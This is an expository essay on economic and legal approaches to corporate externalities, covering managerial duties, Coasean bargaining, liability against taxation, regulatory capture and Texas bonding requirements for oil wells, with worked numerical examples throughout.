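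This gives the best possible result for a single firm whose customers and workers are much alike. If several firms compete, each spends too much on succeeding because it ignores how its rivals' workers and customers gain when it does badly. Magill and colleagues also say that government is better at handling harm to people spread across the economy. Their argument therefore applies to a company that a town depends on for food or work, but not to smoke that drifts over a whole region.

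### Profits that a working market would not allow

In *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), the University of Toronto philosopher Joseph Heath argues that managers have a duty to avoid some profits even if shareholders want them. Society lets firms pursue profit because, in a competitive market, this makes good use of resources. A firm that profits from a market failure cannot appeal to that justification. Heath objects that such behaviour "undermines the social benefits that justify the profit orientation" (quoted in a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). His argument does not rely on any special loyalty to customers or neighbours.

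The dirty process earns an extra 30 only because the plant doesn't pay for 80 of damage. A manager who follows Heath should therefore decide as if the tax already existed, running the first plant clean but the older one dirty. Heath also wants managers to look to the policy objectives behind regulation, and a manager who did so could hardly lobby to repeal the tax.

Critics think Heath put the duty on too few people. *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, an article in *Business Ethics Quarterly*, argues that there is no reason to expect efficient markets if managers behave well while everyone else exploits market failures. Mejia and Mass explain that Heath's *Ethics for Capitalists* (2023) extends the approach to any economic actor. Blunden's *Between Market Failures and Justice Failures* (2022) addresses Abraham Singer's separate objection that Heath gives managers no duties based on equality.

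The more basic worry is that real markets have many failures at once. Steinberg (2017) argues in *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World* that Heath's approach does not apply to such markets. The duty could do more harm than good when the firm is a monopoly, which already produces too little in order to keep its price high. If it counts the damage from its smoke as its own cost, it produces even less, and customers could lose more than the neighbours gain. That is a good reason for caution about small harms, but it seems less important when a firm does 80 of damage to earn 100.

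### Whether managers should make public policy

Friedman compared a manager who spends money on social goals with an unelected civil servant, and Hart and Zingales partly agree. Companies don't choose managers for their social values, or for their ability to represent the values of investors or society. A manager with more freedom might also just please the people he sees every day. They give the example of a company that stops doing business with Russia under pressure from its workers, a decision they think managers should not make without consulting shareholders.

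They want shareholders to vote on such questions instead. Most people own shares through funds and can't study hundreds of companies, so a fund could announce in advance how it would vote. Vanguard, for example, could offer a "light green" index fund that supports cutting emissions when this costs up to $100 a tonne, and a "dark green" one that goes up to $200. The number of votes would probably be manageable for most companies. S&P 500 companies received on average less than half a proposal a year on social and environmental issues between 2010 and 2019, although Exxon received about 7.5.

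Hart and Zingales also deny that profit is a neutral goal. If the plant runs clean, some shareholders lose money, but if it runs dirty, the socially minded shareholders lose something they care about more. Hart and Zingales describe Elon Musk's decision to provide satellite internet to Ukraine through SpaceX in the same way. They call it a tax on minority investors, but say that refusing would have been a tax on Musk and every shareholder who thought helping Ukraine mattered more than the money.

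US law makes it harder to discuss these trade-offs openly. In *Dodge v. Ford* (1919) and *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), courts insisted that a for-profit company must serve its stockholders' financial interests. But judges seldom question a manager who says a decision will pay off in the long run. Hart and Zingales object that managers can then do good only by lying about their reasons, so shareholders never get to debate what they are giving up.

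Shareholder votes deal with the complaint that managers are spending other people's money without permission. They only partly deal with the complaint about democracy, because people with more shares have more votes and a plant's neighbours have none. How serious this is depends on what the firm is doing. A plant needs no special authority to stop making smoke. Hart and Zingales would limit votes to matters where a company can achieve something its shareholders could not easily do themselves, but they count political pressure among these. In 2015 Angie's List, a company based in Indianapolis, cancelled a $40 million expansion there in protest at a religious freedom law that opponents said was aimed at LGBT people, and the state then amended the law. Friedman's objection is much stronger in this case than it is for smoke because, whatever the law's merits, a company helped to change something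 elected representatives had passed.

Another difficulty is that people may disagree about what counts as harm. Hart and Zingales consider a company that distributes an abortion pill, and admit that some shareholders would see a large benefit where others would see a large harm. A shareholder vote still produces a decision, but not necessarily the one that does the most for the group as a whole.

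### Whether corporate promises weaken the demand for law

In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School object to the idea that corporate leaders should look after workers, customers and communities as well as shareholders. They argue that leaders have little incentive to do so and have not used their discretion this way in the past. They also argue that promises to look after these groups raise false hopes and may delay laws that would really protect people.

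Suppose there are ten plants like the first one, and society gains 50 a year from each that runs clean. If one plant volunteers now, nine years before a tax that would clean up all ten, society gains 450 over those years. But if its example persuades the legislature to delay the tax by a year, society loses the 450 it would have gained from the other nine plants that year, which cancels the benefit. A promise the firm doesn't keep is worse, because it causes the delay without any gain.

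Hart and Zingales cite the article as a criticism of stakeholder theories, but it applies less to their own proposal, which doesn't depend on trusting managers. Shareholder votes can also make laws more likely. If ExxonMobil's owners stopped it from lobbying against climate policy, a carbon tax would lose a powerful opponent. And where a constitution forbids a law, or no authority could pass it, there is much less legislation for a firm's promise to delay.

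The objection is most convincing when a firm makes a promise that costs it little just as a legislature is drafting a rule. If firms volunteer mainly because they expect regulation, those with the most reason to volunteer may also gain the most from stopping the rule. A firm can reduce this suspicion by supporting a law that would require what it promised. Such a law would often benefit the firm too, because its competitors would have to pay the same costs.

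## The view that courts and private bargaining should do the work

Friedman relied on legislators to correct harm, and Hart and Zingales rely largely on shareholders. Other economists and lawyers would rely mainly on the people who suffer the harm. Victims can pay a firm to stop, sell it permission to continue, or sue it afterwards. These methods don't require officials to decide in advance how much pollution to allow, or managers to care about the neighbours.

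### Bargaining over the smoke

Coase thought Pigou's followers were wrong to ask how to restrain a factory whose smoke harms its neighbours, because stopping the smoke harms the factory and its customers. He wanted to know which harm was more serious. One of his examples was a London confectioner who had used the same noisy machinery for decades when a doctor built a consulting room against his kitchen wall. The noise kept the doctor from listening to his patients' chests, and in 1879 a court ordered the confectioner to stop.

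Coase pointed out that the doctor and the confectioner could still have made a deal. If the machinery was worth more to the confectioner than quiet was to the doctor, the confectioner could have paid the doctor to put up with the noise. If the confectioner had won the case, the doctor could have paid him to stop.

Suppose the plant from the earlier examples has a single neighbour, who suffers the entire harm of 80. Bargaining is free, and the two split any gain equally. The older plant earns only 10 with its clean process.

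| | The plant has a right to pollute | The neighbour has a right to clean air |
|---|---|---|
| First plant | Neighbour pays 55, plant runs clean (plant 125, neighbour −55) | No payment, plant runs clean (plant 70, neighbour 0) |
| Older plant | No deal, plant runs dirty (plant 100, neighbour −80) | Plant pays 85, runs dirty (plant 15, neighbour 5) |

The first plant runs clean and the older one runs dirty, whoever holds the right, which is the best result for society at both.

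Bargaining can also find solutions that a regulator misses. Suppose the neighbour could avoid all the harm by spending 20 on filters and indoor drying. The first plant should then run dirty, because 100 minus 20 is more than 70. An official who set a tax of 80 without knowing about the filters would make the plant run clean. In a bargain, whoever would otherwise bear the harm has a reason to get the filters installed.

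Coase also considered whether a firm might threaten to do more harm to get a larger payment. He thought such threats would not affect what the two sides finally did. That seems too optimistic, because if neighbours pay plants not to pollute, someone may build a plant just to collect the money.

### When bargaining costs too much

Economists later called this result the Coase theorem, but Medema (2020) explains in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* that Coase did not intend to offer a theorem. He used frictionless bargaining as a "convenient fiction" to show what was wrong with Pigou's approach. In practice, someone has to find the other parties, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it.

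Suppose each unit in the example is $1,000, and the harm costs 8,000 households $10 each. Switching the first plant to the clean process is worth $50,000 to society, or $6.25 per household. If contacting a household and collecting its share costs more than $6.25, the deal isn't worth making. Even if it costs less, a household that refuses to pay will still get clean air if enough others pay.

Giving every household a right to forbid the smoke causes a different problem. The older plant would pay up to $90,000 for permission to do $80,000 of harm, but it needs the consent of all 8,000 households. Any one of them could hold out for most of the $10,000 difference.

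If no deals happen, the law decides what the plants do:

| What the law gives the households | First plant | Older plant | Total for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Dirty | Dirty | 40 |
| A right to forbid the smoke | Clean | Clean | 80 |
| A right to damages | Clean | Dirty | 90 |

Damages work best because the older plant can pay for the harm without getting everyone's consent. Courts sometimes choose this remedy. In a Victorian case that Coase describes, fumes from a chemical works darkened a neighbour's coconut matting. The judge refused to order the works to stop the fumes but left the neighbour free to sue for damages.

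People not yet born cannot bargain. The market protects them a little, because land loses value if buyers expect buried waste to leak into it, so today's owner has a reason to object. This works only for harm that people foresee and that stays in one place. A legally appointed trustee could bargain for future people, but would have to estimate the harm to them and decide how much to accept, much as a regulator does.

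Coase accepted much of this. He wrote that government regulation could well improve matters when smoke affects a vast number of people, though he believed economists overestimated its advantages. He also thought doing nothing would often be best, because regulating can cost more than it gains. In his view, only detailed study of how markets, firms and governments handle such problems could show where regulation should stop.

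### Liability as a price paid afterwards

Damages work like a tax that the firm pays only if it does harm. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell 2002) gives the example of an accident that would cause harm of 100 and becomes less likely as the firm takes more care.

| Care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 |
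| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 |

Moderate care is best for society. High care would prevent more accidents, but it costs 3 more than moderate care and reduces expected harm by only 2. Under strict liability, the firm pays for its own care and for any harm it does, so its expected cost is the figure in the last column and it also chooses moderate care. The court can get this result without knowing the probabilities or the cost of care.

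*Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell, 2010) gives the example of a tax on oil shipments. The state can tax each tonne that a tanker carries but cannot practically adjust the tax for hull strength or crew training. The owner would therefore save no tax by training the crew better, hiring a pilot boat or installing sonar. Under liability, each of these precautions reduces what the owner expects to pay in damages, and so does any precaution that no official has thought of.

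Shavell suggests that liability is probably better for oil spills and crane accidents, and a tax for air pollution. A tonne of a pollutant tends to do similar harm whichever firm emits it, so taxing every firm at the same rate causes little error, while victims may be unable to prove whose smoke hurt them. The state can also use both. If a voyage does 10 of expected harm and victims sue 70 percent of the time, the best policy in his model is full damages plus a tax of 3. A court could instead multiply the damages to make up for the cases that are never brought, but this works only if the firm can afford the larger sum.

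### Shavell's four tests

The four factors in Shavell's 1984 article work as tests of whether courts or regulators should control a risk.

The people who create a risk usually know more about it than a regulator does, which is a reason to prefer liability. Someone cutting down a tree in the back garden knows more than any agency about the danger to the neighbour's garage. But some precautions are common knowledge, such as driving slowly past a school, and a regulator may know more than a firm about what a chemical does to the body.

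Regulation has the advantage over lawsuits when a hotel fire or a dam collapse could do more damage than the property's owner can pay for. It also has the advantage when a firm may escape being sued, for example because a person with lung cancer doesn't know whether a workplace, medical X-rays or neither caused it.

Liability costs less to run than regulation when accidents are rare. If proper care prevented every accident, liability would cost nothing to run, while a regulator would still have to pay inspectors. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, from a 1994 National Academy of Engineering volume, also suggests that courts may be cheaper for very unlikely events, since writing and enforcing rules takes time and money.

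In his 1983 paper, Shavell tentatively concluded that society has made broadly sensible choices by leaving ordinary accidents mainly to the courts and regulating serious risks to health and the environment. He was tentative because interest groups also influence which activities governments regulate.

The tests often give conflicting results for the same activity, which is why his 1983 paper recommended using both tools. In its numerical example, an accident would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on the firm. With regulation alone, the best rule requires every firm to spend about $86 on care. The table shows the results when victims can also sue.

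| Each firm's assets | Chance that victims sue | Best required spending | Firms that spend only the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | $70 | Those that would do less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 | 65% | $76 | Those that would do less than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 | 50% | $86 | All of them |

In the first two rows, the regulator can relax the rule for the safest firms because the threat of damages makes the other firms spend more than the rule requires.

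The regulator may also know something about the hazard that firms do not. In a variant of the first row, the best requirement rises to $81 if the hazard is worse than firms believe. If it is milder than they believe, the regulator should require nothing, because the fear of damages already makes firms careful enough.

Using both tools this way requires that a firm can still be liable after meeting the standard, which Shavell describes as the general legal principle. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, object that courts make mistakes, and that if firms cannot predict what they will have to pay, some will stay out of useful businesses. They argue that meeting a safety standard should sometimes protect a firm from suit completely and at other times reduce its penalty. Their argument applies when an activity does more good for society than the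 firm earns from it. This may be true of a new medicine, but it seems less likely of a plant that makes an ordinary product and emits a lot of smoke.

### Strict liability or negligence for a new hazard

In the example of the accident that does 100 of harm, a court applying negligence would need to know that moderate care reduces the risk from 15 to 10 percent, and high care only to 8, before it could decide what care was reasonable. For a familiar hazard, it can look at what careful firms normally do. A new hazard has no established practice, and the firm probably understands it better than the judge. Under strict liability, the court does not have to decide what care was reasonable, because the firm is liable for the harm however careful it was.

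Under negligence, careful firms also don't pay for the harm they do. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, uses the example of taxis. If careful drivers don't pay for the pedestrians they hit, fares are too low, people take too many taxis, and there are too many accidents. Suppose a firm in the accident example earns 8 from each job after paying for moderate care, but each job still causes 10 in expected harm, so society loses 2. The firm takes the job under negligence but not under strict liability. This matters most for hazards that nobody yet knows how to make safe, because much of the risk may remain however careful the firm is.

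Strict liability also helps customers who don't understand the risk. In Shavell's example, restaurants pay for every case of food poisoning, so the price of a meal includes the risk, and diners buy the right number of meals even if they don't know how likely they are to get ill. This doesn't work for deaths, because money cannot compensate the person who died.

Negligence does better than strict liability when firms often escape suit. Suppose victims sue only half the time. Under strict liability, the firm expects to pay 7.5 if it takes no care and 8 if it takes moderate care (3 for the care and 5 in damages), so it takes none. Under negligence, moderate care costs 3 and frees the firm from damages, so the firm takes it. But this result depends on the court knowing what level of care is reasonable, which is difficult with a new hazard.

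Neither negligence nor strict liability can make a firm guard against a danger it has no way of discovering. Strict liability makes the firm pay for the harm anyway, which may discourage useful inventions, but it also gives firms a reason to look for dangers that a court wouldn't have expected them to find. The case for relying on liability for new technologies, including AI, therefore depends heavily on which rule courts apply.

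### Large harms and the limits of suing

Large harms weaken the case for liability most on two of Shavell's tests, whether the firm can pay and whether it may escape suit. Suppose a firm with assets of 100 has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of doing 10,000 of harm. The expected harm is 10 a year, but the firm can lose at most 100, so it expects to pay only 0.1. Shavell notes that a tax suffers less from this problem, because a firm can often afford the expected harm even when it could not pay for the actual harm. This firm could pay a tax of 10 a year. But setting that tax requires estimating the 1 in 1,000 chance beforehand, and the main attraction of liability was that the court didn't need to know it.

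A firm may also escape suit when the harm it causes is spread thinly over many people. Few people will sue over $10, even if 8,000 households have each lost that much. In other cases, victims cannot prove that the firm harmed them. If a pollutant raises the number of cancers in a town from 100 to 130, none of the 130 patients can show that theirs is one of the extra 30. A court that requires each patient to prove that the pollutant probably caused the illness will reject every claim, and the firm will pay nothing for the 30 cancers it caused.

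Courts have tried to adapt, and in areas such as toxic substances they have in effect become small regulatory agencies with their own institutions, according to *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*. This brings some of the costs that were supposed to make regulation the more expensive choice. Lawsuits also still require a defendant, and if a disease takes thirty years to appear, the firm may have closed by then.

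## The view that government correction fails as markets do

Where bargaining and lawsuits fall short, someone in government has to set a tax, write a rule or issue permits. Public choice economists question whether that person would get it right. They assume that voters, officials and lobbies pursue their own interests in politics, as buyers and sellers do in markets. According to the encyclopedia entry *Buchanan, James M. (1919-2013)*, James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, two founders of the approach, held that people do not become devoted to the public good when they move from the private sphere to the public one. On this view, a plant manager who ignores 80 of damage to his neighbours would not start caring about strangers if he became a minister.

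Buchanan aimed the argument at Pigou's followers, who treated a gap between private and social cost as a reason for government to act. In *Politics, Policy, and the Pigovian Margins* (1962), he replied that voting also creates such gaps, because a majority can impose costs on everyone else. Suppose a pollution tax would cost each of 51 voters 1 and save each of the other 49 voters 3. The tax would produce a net gain of 96, but it would lose by 51 votes to 49. According to the foreword to Econlib's edition of Buchanan's *The Demand and Supply of Public Goods*, public choice scholars wanted proof that politics would succeed before they accepted a market failure as a case for government.

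### Why firms prefer a quota to a tax

Suppose ten identical plants make the same product. Each can make up to 10 units a year at a cost of 10 a unit, and each unit does 6 of harm to the neighbours. Customers will buy 100 units if the price is 12, and 80 if it is 16. Nobody charges for the harm, so the plants make 100 units and earn 20 each, just enough to make a plant worth building. The best output for society is 80, because customers value further units at less than 16, the production cost plus the harm. The government can achieve this with a quota of 8 units per plant or a tax of 6 per unit.

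| | Units sold | Price | Profit per plant | Tax revenue | Total for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 100 | 12 | 20 | 0 | 600 |
| Quota of 8 units per plant | 80 | 16 | 48 | 0 | 640 |
| Tax of 6 per unit | 80 | 16 | 0 | 480 | 640 |

The last column is what the goods are worth to customers, minus the cost of making them and the harm. The quota and the tax have the same effect on customers and neighbours, but the 480 that customers pay above the cost of production goes to the treasury under the tax and to the plants under the quota. The quota leaves the plants better off than no correction, because the government has organised a cut in output that they could not legally have agreed among themselves. The tax eliminates their profit, at least until some plants wear out and nobody replaces them.

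In a 1975 article, Buchanan and Tullock used this difference to explain why governments so often control pollution with direct orders, although most economists would rather tax it. According to Yohe's summary in *Polluters' Profits and Political Response*, a comment that shares their title, firms prefer limits on quantity and have the means to press politicians for them. Under tradable permits, the plants do as well as under the tax if the government auctions the 80 permits, and as well as under the quota if it gives them away. Fullerton (2001), in *A Framework to Compare Environmental Policies*, showed that eight kinds of policy can have the same effect on efficiency while benefiting different people.

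The plants keep their gain only if no new plants can enter the market. A new plant making 10 units at a price of 16 would earn 60 a year, so the government also has to refuse quotas to newcomers. The Chicago economist George Stigler thought this explained what industries ask governments for. In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler (1971) asked why American oil companies had sought limits on imports, which cost the public $5 billion or more a year, when $2.5 billion in cash would have served them as well. He answered that existing refiners would have had to share the cash with every new refiner. A tariff would also have kept out foreign oil, but the treasury would have received the gain. He predicted that any industry with enough political power would try to control entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airline since its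 creation in 1938.

### Why the few outweigh the many

Stigler's central claim was that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. The public would put up with this because each taxpayer loses little. If the money in the example is in thousands of dollars, choosing the quota over the tax costs the treasury $480,000. Each of 48,000 taxpayers then loses $10, while each plant gains $48,000.

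Finding out about the quota would take most taxpayers more than $10 worth of time. Those who did find out could hardly vote on it, because elections are infrequent and cover hundreds of issues at once. Stigler pointed out that a politician cannot stay in office on the combined support of everyone who opposes oil quotas, farm subsidies, airport subsidies and unnecessary navy shipyards. Few of these people care much about any one issue, while the industries that benefit will work hard to elect someone more obliging. In return, an industry gives a party votes and resources such as campaign contributions and jobs for party workers. Stigler suggested that so many politicians are lawyers because everyone needs lawyers, and a business can therefore reward a congressman by hiring his firm.

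Stigler's own evidence was thin. In the early 1930s American states limited the weight of trucks, and he found that the limits were stricter where railway journeys were short, which is where trucks competed most with trains. But Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that thinly populated states would have longer railway journeys and also fewer people for heavy trucks to endanger, which could explain their looser limits. That explanation works less well for Texas and Louisiana, which allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station but only 7,000 if it served two or more, and so competed with the railway.

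### What politicians hold back

Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, doubted that an industry would get everything it wanted. In Peltzman (1976), *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, politicians seek the largest possible majority, and they lose some votes when prices rise. The ten plants would like a quota much tighter than 8:

| Quota per plant | Price | Profit of all ten plants | Total for society |
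|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 200 | 600 |
| 8 | 16 | 480 | 640 |
| 7 | 18 | 560 | 630 |
| 6 | 20 | 600 | 600 |
| 5.5 | 21 | 605 | 577.5 |

Tightening the quota from 8 to 7 gives the plants another 80 and costs customers 150. A politician might still gain from it, if the plants notice and most customers don't. Going from 6 to 5.5 gives the plants only 5 and costs customers 57.5, so hardly any politician would bother. Peltzman's general condition for the price that wins the most votes is

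M_π × (dπ/dp) = −M_p

The left side is the support a politician gains from the extra profit of a slightly higher price, and the right side is the support lost among customers. At the industry's profit-maximizing price, dπ/dp is zero, but a higher price still loses support among customers. The politician therefore always sets a lower price than that, even if only one group is supposed to benefit.

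This led Peltzman to predict that politicians gain most by regulating industries where prices start near the monopoly or the competitive level, which may explain why they regulated near-monopolies such as telephones as well as competitive trades such as taxis and trucking. He also predicted that regulation would favour producers more in depressions and consumers more in booms.

The political balance can change quickly. In an essay for Lancieri and Zingales's collection *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022), Peltzman recalls working in 1971 for President Nixon's economic advisers, who wanted more competition between railways and trucks. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, told them to drop the plan because most members had truckers and a local branch of the Teamsters union in their districts. Four years later Ford was president, inflation was a major political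 problem and Congress was paying the losses of a bankrupt railway. Ford made the same reform his advisers' highest priority, and within five years Congress had passed all of it.

### Comparing real governments with real markets

Harold Demsetz (1969), in *Information and Efficiency*, criticized economists for finding a flaw in a real market, comparing it with an ideal arrangement and concluding that the government should step in. He called this the "nirvana approach". The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) reprints the passage in which he lists three mistakes that it encourages: assuming that government must do better because the market does badly, expecting correction to cost nothing, and supposing that people could be different from how they are.

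In the earlier plant example, the dirty process leaves society with 20 and the clean one leaves it with 70, so ideal correction gains 50. Suppose instead that a real legislature is equally likely to pass a good tax or a bad rule that leaves society with nothing, and that running the agency costs 10. The expected result is 25, so correction is still worthwhile, but it gains only 5. With slightly worse odds, doing nothing would be better.

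Demsetz's rule applies equally to the alternatives, so someone who rejects the tax because real politicians are flawed cannot assume an ideal court or an ideally responsible firm. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business* makes the related point that whether an institution is centralised, and whether others can contest its decisions, matters more than whether it is an agency, a court or a private arrangement.

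### How firms capture a regulator

Industries can influence the legislature that writes a law or the agency that applies it. Firms often have an advantage because they know their own costs better than a regulator does, and a large difference in staffing makes this worse. In 1890, according to an article from Chicago Booth, the Interstate Commerce Commission had five commissioners and 61 staff to control railways with 700,000 employees. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, describe work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty on industries as complex as finance, where even an honest regulator may end up close to the industry's position because nobody else can supply the expertise.

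Officials who expect to work in the industry later also have a reason not to offend it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, mention a commissioner at a telecommunications regulator who cast a pivotal vote in several decisions that favoured the industry and left just over a year later to become a vice-president at a company the agency regulated. Money mostly influences regulation through elected politicians, who need campaign contributions and can pressure agencies. Firms can threaten regulators with lawsuits or political retaliation, which may deter officials whom jobs or donations would not tempt.

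The least visible channel of influence is a shared outlook. Regulators who deal with an industry every day can come to believe, without being bribed, that what is good for it is good for the public. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president against seeking repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the older such a body got, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things".

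Carpenter and Moss warn that Olney's letter is only a prediction, and that people are too quick to diagnose capture. They ask for three kinds of evidence: an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's, and deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused the shift. Profit alone is weak evidence of capture, since the quota of 8 more than doubles the plants' profits and is still the best output for society. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasters, and later writers blamed the existing stations, which wanted to keep out competitors. Moss and Jonathan Decker found no evidence that the stations had used improper influence, and listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the decision.

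Carpenter and Moss also think that capture no longer usually takes the form Stigler worried about, in which industries acquire rules to keep competitors out. Firms now more often press for weaker rules or none, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. This describes most pollution disputes better than the quota does. An order to install an expensive clean process raises a plant's costs but may not raise the price of its product much, so the owner will fight it. Peltzman has acknowledged that industries often resist new regulation and gain influence over it once it exists.

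### What follows from capture

Some people conclude that governments should correct less. The record of the Civil Aeronautics Board and the Interstate Commerce Commission supports them. Susan Dudley reports in the Stigler collection that removing controls on trucking, railways, airlines and telecommunications brought gains worth 7 to 9 percent of US national income within a decade or two. But those controls mainly restricted competition, so removing them did not leave a large harm uncorrected, whereas removing a pollution rule would.

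Carpenter and Moss offer a better test. They call capture weak if the rule still leaves the public better off than no rule would, and strong if it does not. In the second table, a quota of 7 is weak capture, because the plants have changed the rule in their favour but society still gets 630 instead of the 600 it would get without a rule. At 6 the rule does no good, and at 5.5 society would be better off without it. Carpenter and Moss suspect that strong capture is rare, partly because of case studies of American agencies, which cannot show how common it is elsewhere. If firms have weakened a rule until it does nothing, the remedy is to replace it, because abolishing it gives them what they wanted.

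Others conclude that governments should use simpler tools, such as the Friedmans' flat charge on each unit, which gives firms less to lobby over. But the ten plants would fight such a tax hardest, since it takes away all their profit. The government could reduce some of this opposition by returning part of the revenue. If it returned 200 of the 480 to the ten plants as payments that did not depend on output, each would earn its old profit of 20 and still pay 6 for every unit it made. The treasury would keep 280. However, firms could also lobby for these payments.

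Moss and Carpenter prefer to design agencies that are harder to capture. Their book proposes funding consumer advocates, bringing in experts independent of the industry, and appointing officials to argue against the agency's own proposals. Courts can strike down decisions that lack evidence, and a central office can check the costs and benefits of each agency's rules. Newspapers also help. After they reported on chemicals buried at Love Canal, Congress passed the 1980 Superfund law on toxic waste despite fierce opposition from the chemical industry. The main evidence for this approach is that some agencies resist industry much better than others. One contributor found that the Food and Drug Administration, which has its own scientists, was far more independent than the bureau that regulates gun dealers. This suggests that design matters, but agencies differ in many other ways, and the comparison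 doesn't show how much any one reform would achieve.

The failure of regulators does not imply that society should rely more on firms to restrain themselves. When the quota is as tight as 5.5, abolishing it improves the outcome from 577.5 to 600, even if the plants ignore the harm altogether. Getting from 600 to 640 without a law would require goodwill from the plants. The capture of a regulator is evidence against such goodwill, because a firm that spends money to weaken a rule is putting its profit ahead of its neighbours' losses. Anat Admati, a finance professor at Stanford, shares Zingales's worry that Friedman's doctrine overlooks this kind of lobbying.

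Firms in an industry can differ, however. A trade association may lobby against a rule that some of its members would welcome, and a firm whose owners care enough about the neighbours to run clean has little reason to lobby at all. Such a firm is hard to tell from its competitors, because a firm may support regulation for selfish reasons. Lancieri and Zingales mention that Hewlett-Packard pushed for stricter environmental controls to raise its rivals' costs, and the ten plants would campaign for a quota. Support for a rule is therefore better evidence of restraint when the rule would cost the firm money, as the tax would.

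## Harms that firms cannot or need not pay for

Firms' influence over officials is a reason to reconsider lawsuits as a remedy. Victims bring the cases, and a firm cannot lobby a judge as it can lobby a legislature. But a court can take only what the firm still owns when it rules, and only after someone has proved the harm.

### Firms that own less than the harm they could do

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) models a firm whose assets are smaller than the damage it might cause. Suppose an accident would do 1,000 of harm, and has a 10 percent chance of happening if the firm takes no care and a 1 percent chance if it spends 4 on care. Spending the 4 reduces society's expected harm from 100 to 10. But a firm with assets of 30 loses 30 whether the court awards 30 or 1,000. The table shows what firms of different sizes expect to pay under strict liability.

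| Firm's assets | Without care | With care, including its cost | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 14 | Takes care |
| 200 | 20 | 6 | Takes care |
| 45 | 4.5 | 4.45 | Takes care, just |
| 30 | 3 | 4.3 | Takes none |

Care costs 4 and lowers the firm's chance of losing everything by 9 percentage points, so the firm pays for it only if its assets exceed 4 / 0.09, or about 44. Because care is cheap, a firm with assets of 45 takes it even though the firm could pay less than a twentieth of the damages. If care cost 60, it would still be worthwhile for society, but only firms with assets above 667 would pay for it.

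Too many firms will also enter the business. The firm with assets of 30 expects to lose only 3, so it accepts any project that earns more than 3, although the project's expected harm is 100. Shavell's example is an electricity company with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage. A firm that could cause more harm than it can pay for also has little reason to buy insurance. If a firm with $30,000 in assets buys $100,000 of coverage, 70% of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise have fallen on the victims.

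A negligence rule, under which a careful firm owes no damages, does slightly better here. The firm compares the cost of care, 4, with the damages it can expect to pay if it is careless, 10 percent of its assets, so it takes care if it has more than 40.

Shavell assumed that care does not use up money that victims could later claim. Beard showed in 1990 that dropping this assumption makes care cheaper for a firm that might go bankrupt, because part of what the firm spends would otherwise have gone to victims. Shavell acknowledges this in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005). The effect hardly matters for rare catastrophes, and in the example it only lowers the threshold from 44.4 to 44. But if accidents are likely, it can make a firm too careful. Suppose care costing 4 lowers the chance of a harm of 30 from 90 to 80 percent. Expected harm falls by 3, so the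 care isn't worth its cost. A firm with assets of 20 takes care anyway, because it expects to lose 18 without care and 16.8 with it (the 4, plus 80 percent of the remaining 16).

### What happened when Texas required bonds

Oil and gas drilling is a good test of the model. Wells can blow out, and they can contaminate groundwater if nobody plugs them when they run dry. In 2001 Texas had 5,302 producers, most with revenues below $1 million a year. The state was failing to collect about two-thirds of the fines it imposed on them, usually because the firm had gone out of business with no assets, according to Boomhower's *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (2015).

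That year Texas passed a law requiring every producer to post a bond, which pays the state if the firm goes out of business without cleaning up. Before then, a firm with a clean record could pay $100 a year instead. The bond was $2 for each foot of well depth, or a flat $25,000 for up to 10 wells, $50,000 for up to 99 and $250,000 for more. Nearly all firms bought theirs from an insurer. A safe firm typically paid 1 to 2.5 percent of the bond's value each year, while a risky one could pay over 10 or 15 percent and might also have to post collateral.

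In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) compared firms that already had bonds with similar firms that did not yet have to comply with the law. This was possible because the state required each firm to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003, and firms could not choose their renewal month.

The bond requirement raised the share of firms that left the industry at renewal by about 5 to 7 percentage points, from a normal level of around 10 percent, according to Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*. Among the smallest fifth of firms, 28 percent left that year, compared with 16.5 percent the year before. Among the largest fifth, 7 percent left in both years. The smallest 80 percent of firms also cut production by about 5 percent on average once they had bonds.

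After the law, firms leaving the industry abandoned about 3 unplugged wells a month, down from about 16. Violations of rules that protect water fell by about 24 percent, and blowouts per active drilling rig fell by 69 percent. The blowout figure is less certain than the figures on abandoned wells because it compares the whole state before and after the law, and something else might have changed. Using Louisiana as a comparison reduces the estimated fall to 51 percent.

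The bonds had these effects even though they were much smaller than cleanup costs. A firm with 100 wells had to post only $2,500 a well. Plugging a well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), a summary of research by Sarah Armitage, Judson Boomhower and Catherine Hausman. *Managing Environmental Liability*, by Shih, Muehlenbachs and colleagues, found that in 11 of 13 states, required bonds were too small to cover the average cost of plugging an abandoned well.

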